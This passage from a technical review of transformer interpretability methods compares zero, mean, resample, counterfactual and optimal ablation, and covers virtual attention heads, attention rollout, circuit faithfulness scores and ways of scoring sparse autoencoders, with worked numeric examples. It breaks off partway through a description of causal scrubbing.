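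At the equals sign, the skip connection carries the embedding of "=" plus the vector for the third position. This sum, $x_{=}$, is the same on every input, so it contains no information about $a$ or $b$. It works as a bias, shifting each neuron's input by a fixed amount and so helping to determine when each ReLU switches on. Mean ablation would replace $x_{=}$ with itself and leave the loss at $2.4\times10^{-7}$. One could even remove the connection without changing the model's output, by adding $W_{\text{in}}\,x_{=}$ to the MLP's input bias and $W_U\,x_{=}$ to the logits. The figure of 19.1 shows that the neurons depend on a constant offset, which is a much weaker claim than that the path carries information the model uses in its computation.

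Nanda and colleagues also drop the attention that the equals sign pays to itself, which averages between 0.1% and 0.4% per head. Removing it does not affect performance, and it simplifies the analysis because each head then divides its attention between only two tokens, so the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Each score depends on one input number and closely follows a wave of a single frequency. Replacing the sigmoid with the best-fitting straight line lowered the loss slightly, to $2.12\times10^{-7}$. With this replacement, the attention weight is a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$. The head multiplies this weight by an OV output that also consists of waves, which gives products such as $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$ that appear in the formula for $\cos(w(a+b))$.

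### Replacements that lower the loss

The straight line is one of several replacements that improved the model. The table lists these and some that did not improve it, all from Nanda and colleagues. The key frequencies are the five, out of 56 possible, that the trained model relies on.

| Change to the model | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Remove the skip connection around the MLP (zero ablation) | $9.12\times10^{-7}$ |
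| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with quadratic formulas in sines and cosines | $2.48\times10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the attention sigmoid with a straight line | $2.12\times10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity that $W_L$ reads for the key frequencies | $1.19\times10^{-7}$ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key-frequency components of the logits | $7.24\times10^{-8}$ |
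| Keep only the parts of the neurons that follow $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ | $5.54\times10^{-8}$ |
| Replace the logits with five cosines of $w_k(a+b-c)$ | $4.7\times10^{-8}$ |

A replacement that lowers the loss departs from the original model as much as one that raises it by the same factor. By that standard, the quadratic formulas for the neurons look best, with a loss 3% above the original. The five cosines look worst of the successful replacements because they cut the loss by a factor of five. Dropping the skip connection raises the loss fourfold. A researcher who counts the fivefold improvement as meaningful can't dismiss that increase just because the losses are tiny.

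Part of the improvement also comes free. Suppose someone takes any network for this task, averages its logits over all cases with the same value of $a+b-c$, and uses the averages in place of the originals:

$$g(d)=\frac{1}{113^2}\sum_{a,b}\mathrm{logit}(a,b,\;c=a+b-d),\qquad \mathrm{logit}'(a,b,c)=g(a+b-c)$$

Imposing the form $a+b-c$ on the logits amounts to averaging the network with shifted copies of itself, because the task is unchanged when $a$ and $b$ are shifted and the answers are relabelled to match. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so the loss of an average is never higher than the average of the losses. The new logits therefore cannot have a higher mean loss over all pairs than the old ones. The loss falls because averaging evens out the model's confidence across pairs, and this can happen whether the network adds angles or has memorized a table without using that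 form internally.

The inequality does not cover the further step of discarding 51 of the 56 frequencies, so the lack of harm from that step is a real finding about the network. The opposite test supports this finding, since removing the ten directions that $W_L$ reads for the key frequencies raises the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing. Keeping only those ten halves the original loss. This improvement alone would be much weaker evidence, but together the two results show that the model's good performance depends on these directions and needs little else from the neurons.

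### Paths that exist only in the expanded equations

A skip connection is a real vector that an experimenter can overwrite. Other paths appear only when someone multiplies out the equations. Take a two-layer transformer without MLPs, normalization or position vectors in the stream, and write $W_{OV}$ for the product $W_OW_V$. With the attention patterns treated as given numbers, the logits at position $i$ are

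$$W_UW_E\,t_i+\sum_{h}\sum_j A^h_{ij}\,W_UW_{OV}^hW_E\,t_j+\sum_{h_1,h_2}\sum_j \big(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\big)_{ij}\,W_UW_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}W_E\,t_j .$$

The first term is the direct path, of order zero. The second contains the paths through one head, with $h$ running over the heads of both layers. The third contains the paths through a first-layer head $h_1$ and then a second-layer head $h_2$. Elhage and colleagues call each such pair a virtual attention head, because it has its own attention pattern, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and its own OV circuit. Two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often see heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and suggest that virtual heads may already provide whatever is useful about attending two back.

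With 12 heads per layer there are 144 virtual heads, and none has an output stored anywhere in the model. Ablating a first-layer head would remove its 12 virtual heads, but it would also remove the head's own effect on the logits and its influence on where later heads attend. Elhage and colleagues therefore remove all paths above a chosen order by running the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
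2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Every head now reads the bare embeddings, and the logits contain only the direct path.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add to the stream the output saved in step 2. The logits now contain the direct path and all paths through one head.
4. Repeat, each time adding the outputs saved on the run before. Each repetition lets in paths through one more head, so in a two-layer model the fourth run reproduces the original logits.

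A model with a single number in its stream shows why this works. Let the embedding be 1, let the first head multiply whatever it reads by 0.5, and let the second multiply by 0.4. The normal output is $1+0.5+0.4\times1.5=2.1$. On the second run, both heads read 1, the saved outputs are 0.5 and 0.4, and the model outputs 1. The third run adds these saved outputs to the stream, giving 1.9. The second head now reads 1.5, so its newly saved output is 0.6. The fourth run adds 0.5 and 0.6, giving 2.1. The difference of 0.2 between the third and fourth runs is the virtual head's contribution, $0.5\times0.4$.

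In the real model, the difference in loss between the third and fourth runs is the marginal effect of all virtual heads together. They should be tested as a group because small effects can add up. If each of 144 terms adds 0.01 to the logit of the correct token, removing one changes almost nothing, but removing all of them lowers the logit by 1.44 and divides the token's odds by about four. If the signs were random, the total would typically be only about 0.12. Measuring the size of each term separately can't distinguish these two cases.

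Elhage and colleagues found that the virtual heads had a small marginal effect in their two-layer model, and that the individual heads in the second layer mattered most. They had first decided to ignore virtual heads because of the composition scores in the figure that later turned out to contain a bug. The ablation did not use those scores, so it still supports that decision. This is a good reason to check an omission with a second method that shares no code or assumptions with the first.

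Every run reuses the recorded attention patterns, so any influence of first-layer heads on where second-layer heads attend remains in place. Induction heads depend on that influence. The result therefore justifies dropping only the paths in which one head moves information that another head has already moved. Elhage and colleagues also warn that virtual heads may matter more in larger models.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, had derived the same expansion earlier that year and tested it differently. They trained six-layer networks to memorize random labels, sort letters and find which points lie on a convex hull. They then computed predictions using only a random sample of paths of one length. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. Dong and colleagues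 conclude that a transformer relies almost exclusively on short paths. But their test measures what long paths can do alone, and justifying dropping them requires knowing what the model loses without them. A path that only corrects the errors of shorter paths would look useless in this test even if the model needed it.

### What goes wrong when attention maps leave out skip connections

Beyond the first layer, a transformer's attention patterns are a doubtful guide to which input tokens influenced its output, because the residual stream at each position already mixes information from several tokens. Many people display these patterns to explain the output, assuming that a token with a high attention weight had a large influence. One remedy is to multiply the attention matrices of successive layers, which traces attention back to the input but leaves out the skip connections.

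Dong and colleagues proved how badly a model of that kind behaves. Consider layers made only of attention, without skip connections or MLPs. Each layer replaces the vector at every position with a weighted average of linearly transformed vectors, which tends to make positions more alike. Once the vectors are alike, the queries are alike too, so every position attends in nearly the same way and the averages become more similar still. Let $r$ be the size of what remains after subtracting from all positions the single vector that best fits them. After $L$ layers with $H$ heads each,

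$$r_L\le\left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} r_0^{\,3^L},$$

where $\beta$ is a bound on the size of the weights. If the bracket equals 1 and $r_0=0.1$, the bound is $10^{-3}$ after one layer, $10^{-9}$ after two and $10^{-27}$ after three. The output approaches a matrix of rank one, with the same vector at every position, hence the name rank collapse. The theorem guarantees collapse only for small enough weights and starting differences, though in experiments Dong and colleagues saw it much more widely. With skip connections there is always a path that bypasses every layer and preserves the differences between positions.

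Dong and colleagues also removed the skip connections from three trained language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, and all three collapsed rapidly. The MLPs did not seem to help, but they caution against reading much into this, because without skip connections the MLPs receive inputs unlike any in training. They expect a retrained network to collapse more slowly. The loss of 19.1 in the modular addition model is hard to interpret for the same reason. A breakdown after an ablation can mean that the path carried needed information, or that later parts of the model were working outside their usual range.

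Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, put the skip connections back into attention maps in the simplest possible way. Their method, attention rollout, averages each layer's attention patterns over heads to get $\bar A_l$, mixes the result half and half with the identity matrix $I$, and multiplies across layers:

$$R=\left(\tfrac12\bar A_L+\tfrac12 I\right)\cdots\left(\tfrac12\bar A_1+\tfrac12 I\right)$$

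The entry $R_{ij}$ is supposed to measure how much of input token $j$ has reached position $i$. In terms of the path expansion, rollout keeps the attention patterns, replaces every head's OV circuit with the same multiple of the identity, and ignores the MLPs. A head that copies a token counts the same as one that suppresses it or one that writes almost nothing. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as an approximate description of how attention spreads influence, not as the actual evolution of the model's internal states.

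Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) checked the assumption of an equal split between attention and the skip connection in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They split the output of each attention block into one vector per input position, then measured the length of the part that came from other positions and the length of the part that came from the same position. The mixing ratio is the first length divided by the sum of the two. For BERT-base on Wikipedia text, the ratio is 97.1% when computed from attention weights alone, since heads mostly attend to other tokens. Including the size of what the heads write lowers it to 85.2%. Rollout's half-and-half assumption implies 48.6%, but the ratio is 22.3% with the actual skip connection and 18.8% with LayerNorm as well. For RoBERTa-base, a similar model, the ratio with both included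 is 16.2%.

The discrepancy grows with depth. BERT-base has 12 layers, and if the shares multiplied from layer to layer, a position would keep about 0.03% of its original token under rollout's assumption and about 8% at the measured ratio. No single constant would fix this, because the measured ratio ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across tokens and layers. However, Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the MLPs and measure vector length, which is not the same as importance. For example, their method would count all of the constant that passes around attention in the modular addition model as preserved information, even though it doesn't depend on the input.

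The evidence that rollout identifies the tokens that matter is mixed. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input token in turn and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes and rollout had 0.71. In the first layer the order was reversed, with 0.69 for raw attention and 0.32 for rollout. Raw first-layer attention, where the tokens have not yet mixed, therefore worked about as well as rollout through all six layers. On a sentiment model, DistilBERT, they compared each method's token scores with input gradients (the sensitivity of the output to small changes in each token's embedding), and no method had an average correlation above 0.14. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*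 (2020) adds that these tests compared rollout only with other uses of attention and included no benchmark with relevance labels independent of the model.

Abnar and Zuidema used a model in which every token could attend to every other, but warned that rollout would favour early tokens in models that read left to right. Suppose such a model reads two tokens. The first can attend only to itself, and the second puts all its attention on the first in every layer. After one layer, rollout attributes half of the second position to each token. The first token's share rises to three quarters after two layers and 98% after six, whatever the tokens are. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can see.

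In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested rollout on five open left-to-right models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They scored each sentence of a prompt by its mean attention, maximum attention and rollout value, and they describe no correction for early tokens. Mean and maximum attention agreed fairly well, with squared correlations between 0.67 and 0.96, but rollout was nearly unrelated to either, with squared correlations of 0.054 or less. The choice of how to represent skip connections therefore changed the explanation almost completely.

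Chlenski and colleagues also deleted each sentence in turn and measured how the model's answer shifted. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, they tested how well one model's attention scores predicted the effects of deletions in another. The median squared correlation was 0.002 for mean and maximum attention and 0.003 for rollout. Differences between the models could explain some of this failure, but deletion effects in one model predicted those in another with a median of 0.45. Each kind of attention score was very similar across models, with medians between 0.86 and 0.90. This similarity is weak evidence that the scores are faithful, because every model that processes text from left to right would share a bias towards early tokens.

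## Choosing what stands in for a removed component

Zero and mean ablation give completely different results for the skip connection around attention in the modular addition model, because that path carries the same vector on every input. Most components write both a constant part and a part that varies with the input, so the two methods usually differ less. Researchers can also use substitutes other than zero and the mean, and they must decide which connections to replace and at which tokens.

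### Five substitutes

We write $a(x)$ for a component's output on the input $x$, and $M(x;v)$ for the model's output on $x$ when the vector $v$ replaces $a(x)$. Later layers run as usual on the changed activations.

| Ablation | Substitute $v$ | What it removes | How familiar the result is to later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Everything, including the constant part | Often unfamiliar, because many components never write anything close to zero |
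| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[a(x')]$ | Whatever varies across the chosen inputs $x'$ | Usually near typical outputs, but possibly a vector the component never writes |
| Resample | $a(x')$ for a random $x'$ | The same, while adding information about $x'$ | A real output that may conflict with the rest of the stream |
| Counterfactual | $a(\tilde x)$, where $\tilde x$ is an edited copy of $x$ | Only what the edit changes | Familiar except for the edited detail |
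| Optimal | $\arg\min_v \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;v),M(x)\big)$ | Everything about the particular input | As harmless as a single constant can be |

Mean and resample ablation depend on the choice of inputs $x'$. Much of the evidence comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a book to" with "Mary". If every $x'$ is an IOI prompt, the mean still contains the signal that a name comes next, most of which would be lost in a mean over ordinary text.

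An average can also be unlike any activation the model normally produces. The modular addition model places numbers around circles, and the mean of evenly spaced points on a circle is its centre, which doesn't represent any number. Resampling avoids this problem, but if $x'$ is about Gary and the rest of the residual stream is about John, later layers receive a combination that may never have occurred in training.

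Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion removes the information the component carried about $x$. Spoofing inserts other information, which makes the model treat $x$ as a different input or as something unlike any input. Because the substitutes in zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation don't depend on $x$, all four methods delete as much as possible, and any differences in loss between them must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation always has the lowest loss of the four because it uses the constant with the lowest expected loss. A random substitute's expected loss is an average over constants, so it can't be lower than the loss of the best one.

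In the smallest GPT-2 on IOI, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this account, spoofing makes up about two thirds of the effect that mean ablation measures at a typical component.

Counterfactual ablation also limits spoofing, because the edited prompt shares nearly all its tokens with the original. However, it deletes less information, and someone has to design the edit, which can be hard or impossible outside simple tasks. When Li and Janson ranked components by importance, optimal ablation agreed best with counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

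Some researchers add random noise to the token embeddings instead, which leaves part of the information in place. Li and Janson compared noise with an optimal constant in GPT-2-XL, on prompts that ask for facts about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower. They hid the subject with each method, then restored the original output of a window of five consecutive attention layers at the last token. With noise, the best window recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, and windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. With the constant, these figures were 42.6% and 1.7%. Noise made factual recall look more spread out across the model than the constant did.

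### A large constant and a small signal

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and both answers are equally common. One component writes 10.2 when the right answer is yes and 9.8 when it is no. The rest of the model supplies most of the evidence and subtracts the usual value of 10:

$$\text{logit}_{\text{yes}}-\text{logit}_{\text{no}}=3y+a-10$$

Here $a$ is the component's output, and $y$ is 1 when the right answer is yes and −1 when it is no.

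| Substitute for $a$ | Average loss (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.0400 | 100% |
| Zero | 3.50 | 50% |
| Mean, which is also the optimal constant (10) | 0.0486 | 100% |
| Resample (10.2 or 9.8 at random) | 0.0495 | 100% |
| Counterfactual (the value for the opposite answer) | 0.0590 | 100% |

Zero ablation makes the model answer "no" every time and raises the loss about 400 times as much as mean ablation does. Both results are correct. Later layers do rely on the constant 10, but a bias could supply it instead, and the component's information about the answer is worth less than 0.01 nats.

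*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives a formula that shows how far zero is from anything the model normally encounters. Take two inputs with opposite answers, and let $m$ be the midpoint of the component's two values and $\Delta$ the other input's value minus this one's. A substitute $v$ then lands at

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

on a scale where this input's own value is at 1 and the other input's value is at −1. In the example, the mean lands at 0. Zero lands at −50 when the right answer is yes and at +50 when it is no, so it acts as an extremely strong signal for no. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which uses zero ablation on attention heads, accordingly treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head when nothing replaces it.

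Optimal ablation has its own weakness, because its constant can favour the more common answer. If yes is the right answer 90% of the time, the component's mean becomes 10.16, but the constant that minimizes the loss on the correct answers is about 11.2, which the component never writes. This constant favours yes, so the ablated model's loss is 0.029 nats, lower than the intact model's 0.040. Li and Janson instead compare the ablated model's predictions with the original model's, which keeps the best constant at about 10.15 in this example. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) starts from the mean and minimizes the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the task, so its constants could have some of this bias.

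### Removing the circuit or keeping only the circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections that someone proposes as responsible for a behaviour. One can remove it from the intact model, or keep it and ablate everything else. Arora and colleagues do both, using mean ablation. For a performance measure $m$, they score a circuit on its own as

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,m(\text{circuit only})-m(\text{everything ablated})\,]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,m(\text{intact model})-m(\text{everything ablated})\,]}$$

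A perfect circuit scores 1. When they remove the circuit and keep the rest, the same formula should give 0.

Keeping only a component and removing only that component can give conflicting evidence about its importance. If either of two heads can supply the answer, the model works well with just one of them, so removing one does little. A model that needs both heads fails when one is removed, but it also fails when only that one is kept. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a set of heads in a Llama model that preserved accuracy better than the proposed circuit on several languages when everything else was set to zero. Removing those heads did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that the heads may be redundant, or that setting everything else to zero may have disabled other heads that were interfering.

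Counterfactual prompts also require a choice of direction. One can run the original prompt and give everything outside the circuit its values from the edited prompt, or run the edited prompt and restore the circuit's original values. Either test succeeds if the model reproduces the original answer. Only the first test confines the original signal to the circuit, because restored values can also reach the output through connections outside it, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

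Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested attention heads by both removing and replacing their outputs. They gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, prompts containing 200 letters, each B or C. Raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifted the model's preference between two answer words. When the Bs came first, zero-ablating a single head removed 91% of this shift, and swapping in that head's average output from prompts with the other number of Bs reproduced 97% of it. When the Cs came first, ablating 12 heads removed only 66% of the shift, and swapping their outputs reproduced 76%. With 12 heads chosen by a different method, ablation removed more (70%) but swapping reproduced less (65%). The rest of the model stays active in both tests, so neither shows that the heads are sufficient on their own.

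### Nodes, edges and token positions

Ablating a node replaces a component's output for every later component that reads it. Ablating an edge replaces the output for only one of them, so an experimenter can cut the connection between two heads and leave their other connections alone. The smallest GPT-2 has 156 heads and MLPs but about 32,000 edges, according to Khadka (2026), *MechRL*. An experimenter can also ablate paths from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

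A circuit defined by edges can look much better than it is if the test keeps every outgoing connection of its components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task in which the model should predict D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied how common the words were and kept only the edges that appeared at every word frequency. These shared edges alone gave accuracies between 0.12 and 0.62. Keeping all outgoing connections of the same components raised accuracy to between 0.51 and 0.99. The increase was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest.

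Edge ablation is sometimes a less harsh test than node ablation. Miller and colleagues found that switching from node to edge ablation raised the score of the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. Edge ablation also removes connections between the circuit's components that aren't part of the circuit, and some of these presumably pushed the model away from the right answer.

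Most automatic methods give an edge a single importance score for the whole prompt, so an edge that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another gets zero. An edge with a small effect at every token can also outrank one with a large effect at a single token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured both problems on IOI in the smallest GPT-2. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the edges ranked in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when only the data sample changed. The second problem changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% when only the data sample changed.

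Haklay and colleagues' method scores each edge separately at each position. On a task where the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt, its circuits were as faithful as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. When prompts differ in length, the fifth token may be a verb in one and a name in another, so the method divides prompts into labelled spans, such as the subject or the starting year, and defines the circuit over the spans. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt. A language model can propose the spans. When it was also given information about which tokens influenced the model under study, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels.

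### How far the verdict moves

Miller and colleagues compared the tests in seven earlier works and found that no two used the same method. They then retested three published circuits. In the original test of the IOI circuit, the researchers replaced each node outside the circuit with its mean over prompts containing three unrelated names. They also replaced nodes inside the circuit this way at token positions where the circuit did not use them. The circuit preserved 87% of the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names.

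The median score was well over 100% under edge ablation at specific positions, the method that best matches how Wang and colleagues described the circuit. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ignoring token positions also lowered them. Averaging over more prompts raised the score, and the score also depended on which of the two names appeared first.

The score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The circuit preserves 89% of the average difference, but the average of the two percentages is 137.5%. The original test used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit. Scores also varied widely between individual prompts, with a few reaching tens of thousands of percent. Some of this variation comes from the model itself.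 *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores in the same GPT-2 differ between inputs even with exact patching instead of a faster approximation.

The second circuit completes Python documentation in a four-layer model. With edge ablation, it did much better when the removed edges were replaced with mean values than with resampled ones. Restricting the circuit to its stated token positions lowered its score, the opposite of the IOI result. This drop suggests that the model's computation at other positions is also important.

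The third circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When the whole model was mean-ablated, accuracy was about 33%, the level of random guessing. With resampling it was 0%, because the substitute prompt always named a player of a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. Miller and colleagues note that its discoverers were only trying to locate where recall happens, so this result does not refute them. But it shows that a circuit's score means little unless it is compared with the fully ablated model's score.

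Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a known program, so the right answer was known. The program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only position information, which is the same on every input. The edge is essential under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but irrelevant under resampling, which preserves it. Earlier researchers had counted this edge as part of the true circuit and then faulted three search algorithms based on resampling for not recovering that circuit exactly. When Miller and colleagues used resampling to define the true circuit too, and made all three algorithms work on edges, each recovered it perfectly.

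A gentler substitute can make a circuit look more complete. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuits with 1,000 edges under each kind of ablation. The loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. The hand-built IOI circuit also compared better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had losses 84% or 85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation. That is reasonable if the hand-built circuit is roughly correct, but the tests are partly meant to establish whether it is.

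The choice of ablation also mattered in a recent study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who tested whether edges that appeared in circuits for only one band of word frequencies were specialized for it. In the largest model, adding such edges to the shared ones raised accuracy on their own band by 0.756 under resampling, 0.141 under mean ablation and 0.004 under zero ablation. Under resampling, the edges helped their own band slightly but significantly more than other bands in all five models, while no model showed a significant advantage under mean ablation. The researchers conclude that the advantage probably comes from resampling. But the lack of significance is weak evidence for this, because the estimated advantage in the largest model was bigger under mean ablation (0.048 against 0.023). The zero-ablation results are even weaker evidence, since zero ablation left the larger models close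 to chance.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well ablating one head at a time identifies the backup heads in the IOI circuit, which take over when other heads fail. The method scored 0.603 when the ablated head's output was replaced with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with the mean, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some findings do hold when the substitute changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two automatic methods to build circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. They zero-ablated each circuit and compared the damage with that from ablating a random set of the same size and composition. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage, but ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much. The difference between ablating a task's own circuit and another task's was 0.7 percentage points of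 accuracy with one method and 5.4 with the other. For circuits of individual neurons, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points. These conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

The choice of search method had a larger effect. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared an average of 23% of the components that appeared in either circuit, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

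*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the substitute, the metric, the size threshold and several other choices together. The resulting circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, with instability scores of 0.27 and 0.42 respectively, so they carry information about the model. However, choosing a circuit by its faithfulness score can still lead to the wrong one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four search methods on fourteen tasks, with 30 runs each. Even when two circuits were the same size and came from the same method, the one with the better faithfulness score sometimes performed the task worse on new prompts.

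### Matching the ablation to the claim

Harsh substitutes, such as zero, the mean or random samples, are better for showing that a model can do without a component. If they barely change the model's predictions, the optimal constant must do at least as well. Large damage from these substitutes is much weaker evidence that the component's information matters, because spoofing may have caused it. Optimal ablation gives the strongest evidence that the information matters, because the damage remains even with the most favourable constant.

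Zero ablation also suits a claim about deletion, such as the claim that a head can be pruned without a replacement. Miller and colleagues recommend it if an IOI circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. If the circuit should explain only which name the model outputs, they recommend mean ablation over IOI prompts. Mean ablation also suits the claim a researcher makes by dropping a path from an explanation but allowing a constant in its place.

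The most direct test of a claim about a single distinction, such as which of two people receives the book, is a counterfactual prompt that changes only that distinction. Resampling suits a claim that certain differences between inputs are irrelevant to a component. Causal scrubbing extends resampling to a whole hypothesis by swapping activations between inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis.

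The ablated parts should match the circuit's description. A circuit specified by edges needs edge ablation, and one specified at particular tokens needs ablation at those tokens. Any substitute does some damage merely by disturbing the model. The random sets of Li and Subramani are one control for this. As another control, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares each ablation in a vision model with other perturbations of the same size at the same place.

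## Turning a loss difference into a verdict

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats and a simplified version has 3.2. It is hard to say whether 0.2 nats is a lot, so researchers usually compare it with the damage from an ablation:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{simplified}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

If the ablated model has a loss of 10, the simplified version recovers 6.8 of 7 nats, or 97%. If the ablated model has a loss of 4, it recovers 0.8 of 1 nat, or 80%. The simplification is the same in both cases, so a percentage means little without its baseline. Reporting the original, simplified and ablated losses lets readers recompute the score against another baseline.

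Researchers commonly score sparse autoencoders against a very lenient baseline. They replace the residual stream at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compare the resulting loss with the loss from zero-ablating the stream there. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for these autoencoders, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both define the score this way. Zeroing the stream destroys everything the model has computed up to that layer, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, raised this objection to their own result, in which a 16-million-unit autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2%.

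### Lost performance as lost training compute

Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the simplified model's loss by how much training compute a language model would need to reach it. For GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted, this was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4, and the 98.2% figure is for the same reconstruction.

They are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. As an illustration, let the loss of a model trained with compute $C$ be

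$$L(C)=E+\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-0.05},$$

where $C_0$ is the original model's compute and $E$ is a part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. A model with a tenth of the compute has a loss only $10^{0.05}-1=0.12$ nats higher. If zero ablation raises the loss by 6.8 nats, a simplification that costs 0.12 nats recovers 98.2% of the loss and 10% of the compute.

This measure is still uncommon. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* for a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They approximated each of the model's weight matrices, apart from the embeddings, as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents, and trained a second network to predict which subcomponents the model needs at each token. The table gives their losses and compute scores and, for comparison, the loss recovered when the baseline is uniform guessing over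 the vocabulary (a loss of 10.83 nats).

| Version of the model | Loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Unneeded subcomponents partly removed at random | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Unneeded subcomponents removed completely | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with predicted importance above 0.5 kept | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

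The compute measure separates versions whose loss-recovered scores are within four points of each other. It is also very sensitive near the top of its scale, where a loss increase of about 0.01 nats lowers the compute figure by nearly a fifth.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their scores of 8% to 27% compare well with OpenAI's 10%, since OpenAI replaced only one layer. They add that the comparison assumes both original models used their training compute with similar efficiency. Another difference is that Bushnaq and colleagues read the equivalent compute off the original model's own training curve. This tends to give higher percentages, because a model partway through training usually has a higher loss than one whose training schedule was planned for that amount of compute.

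*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also uses training compute, but to compare ordinary models with variants designed to be interpretable. It fits the lowest loss each kind can reach at a given compute budget. This measures the penalty for building a model to be interpretable, whereas OpenAI's method measures the penalty for replacing part of a finished model.

The compute measure requires a training curve, which many developers don't publish. It also works better for ordinary text than for a narrow task such as choosing between two names, because performance on a narrow task may not improve smoothly during training. The measure is still an average, so a simplified GPT-4 with the same loss as a much smaller model may make different mistakes from that model.

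### Causal scrubbing

Many explanations consist of claims about what each part of a model computes, and it isn't obvious which activations to replace when testing them. In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a general procedure in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. If an explanation is right, many activations can be swapped between inputs without harming the model. Causal scrubbing makes all these swaps at once and measures the loss.

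Take a network that receives three numbers and must decide whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D answers yes if either check succeeds, and part C is irrelevant. The test works backwards from the output:

1. Write the hypothesis as a graph with a node for each check, and match each node to a part of the network.
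2. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). The right answer is yes, and the final output will be scored against it.
3. Pick a random input for which D should also answer yes, such as (8, 0, 4). Here A's check succeeds and B's fails.
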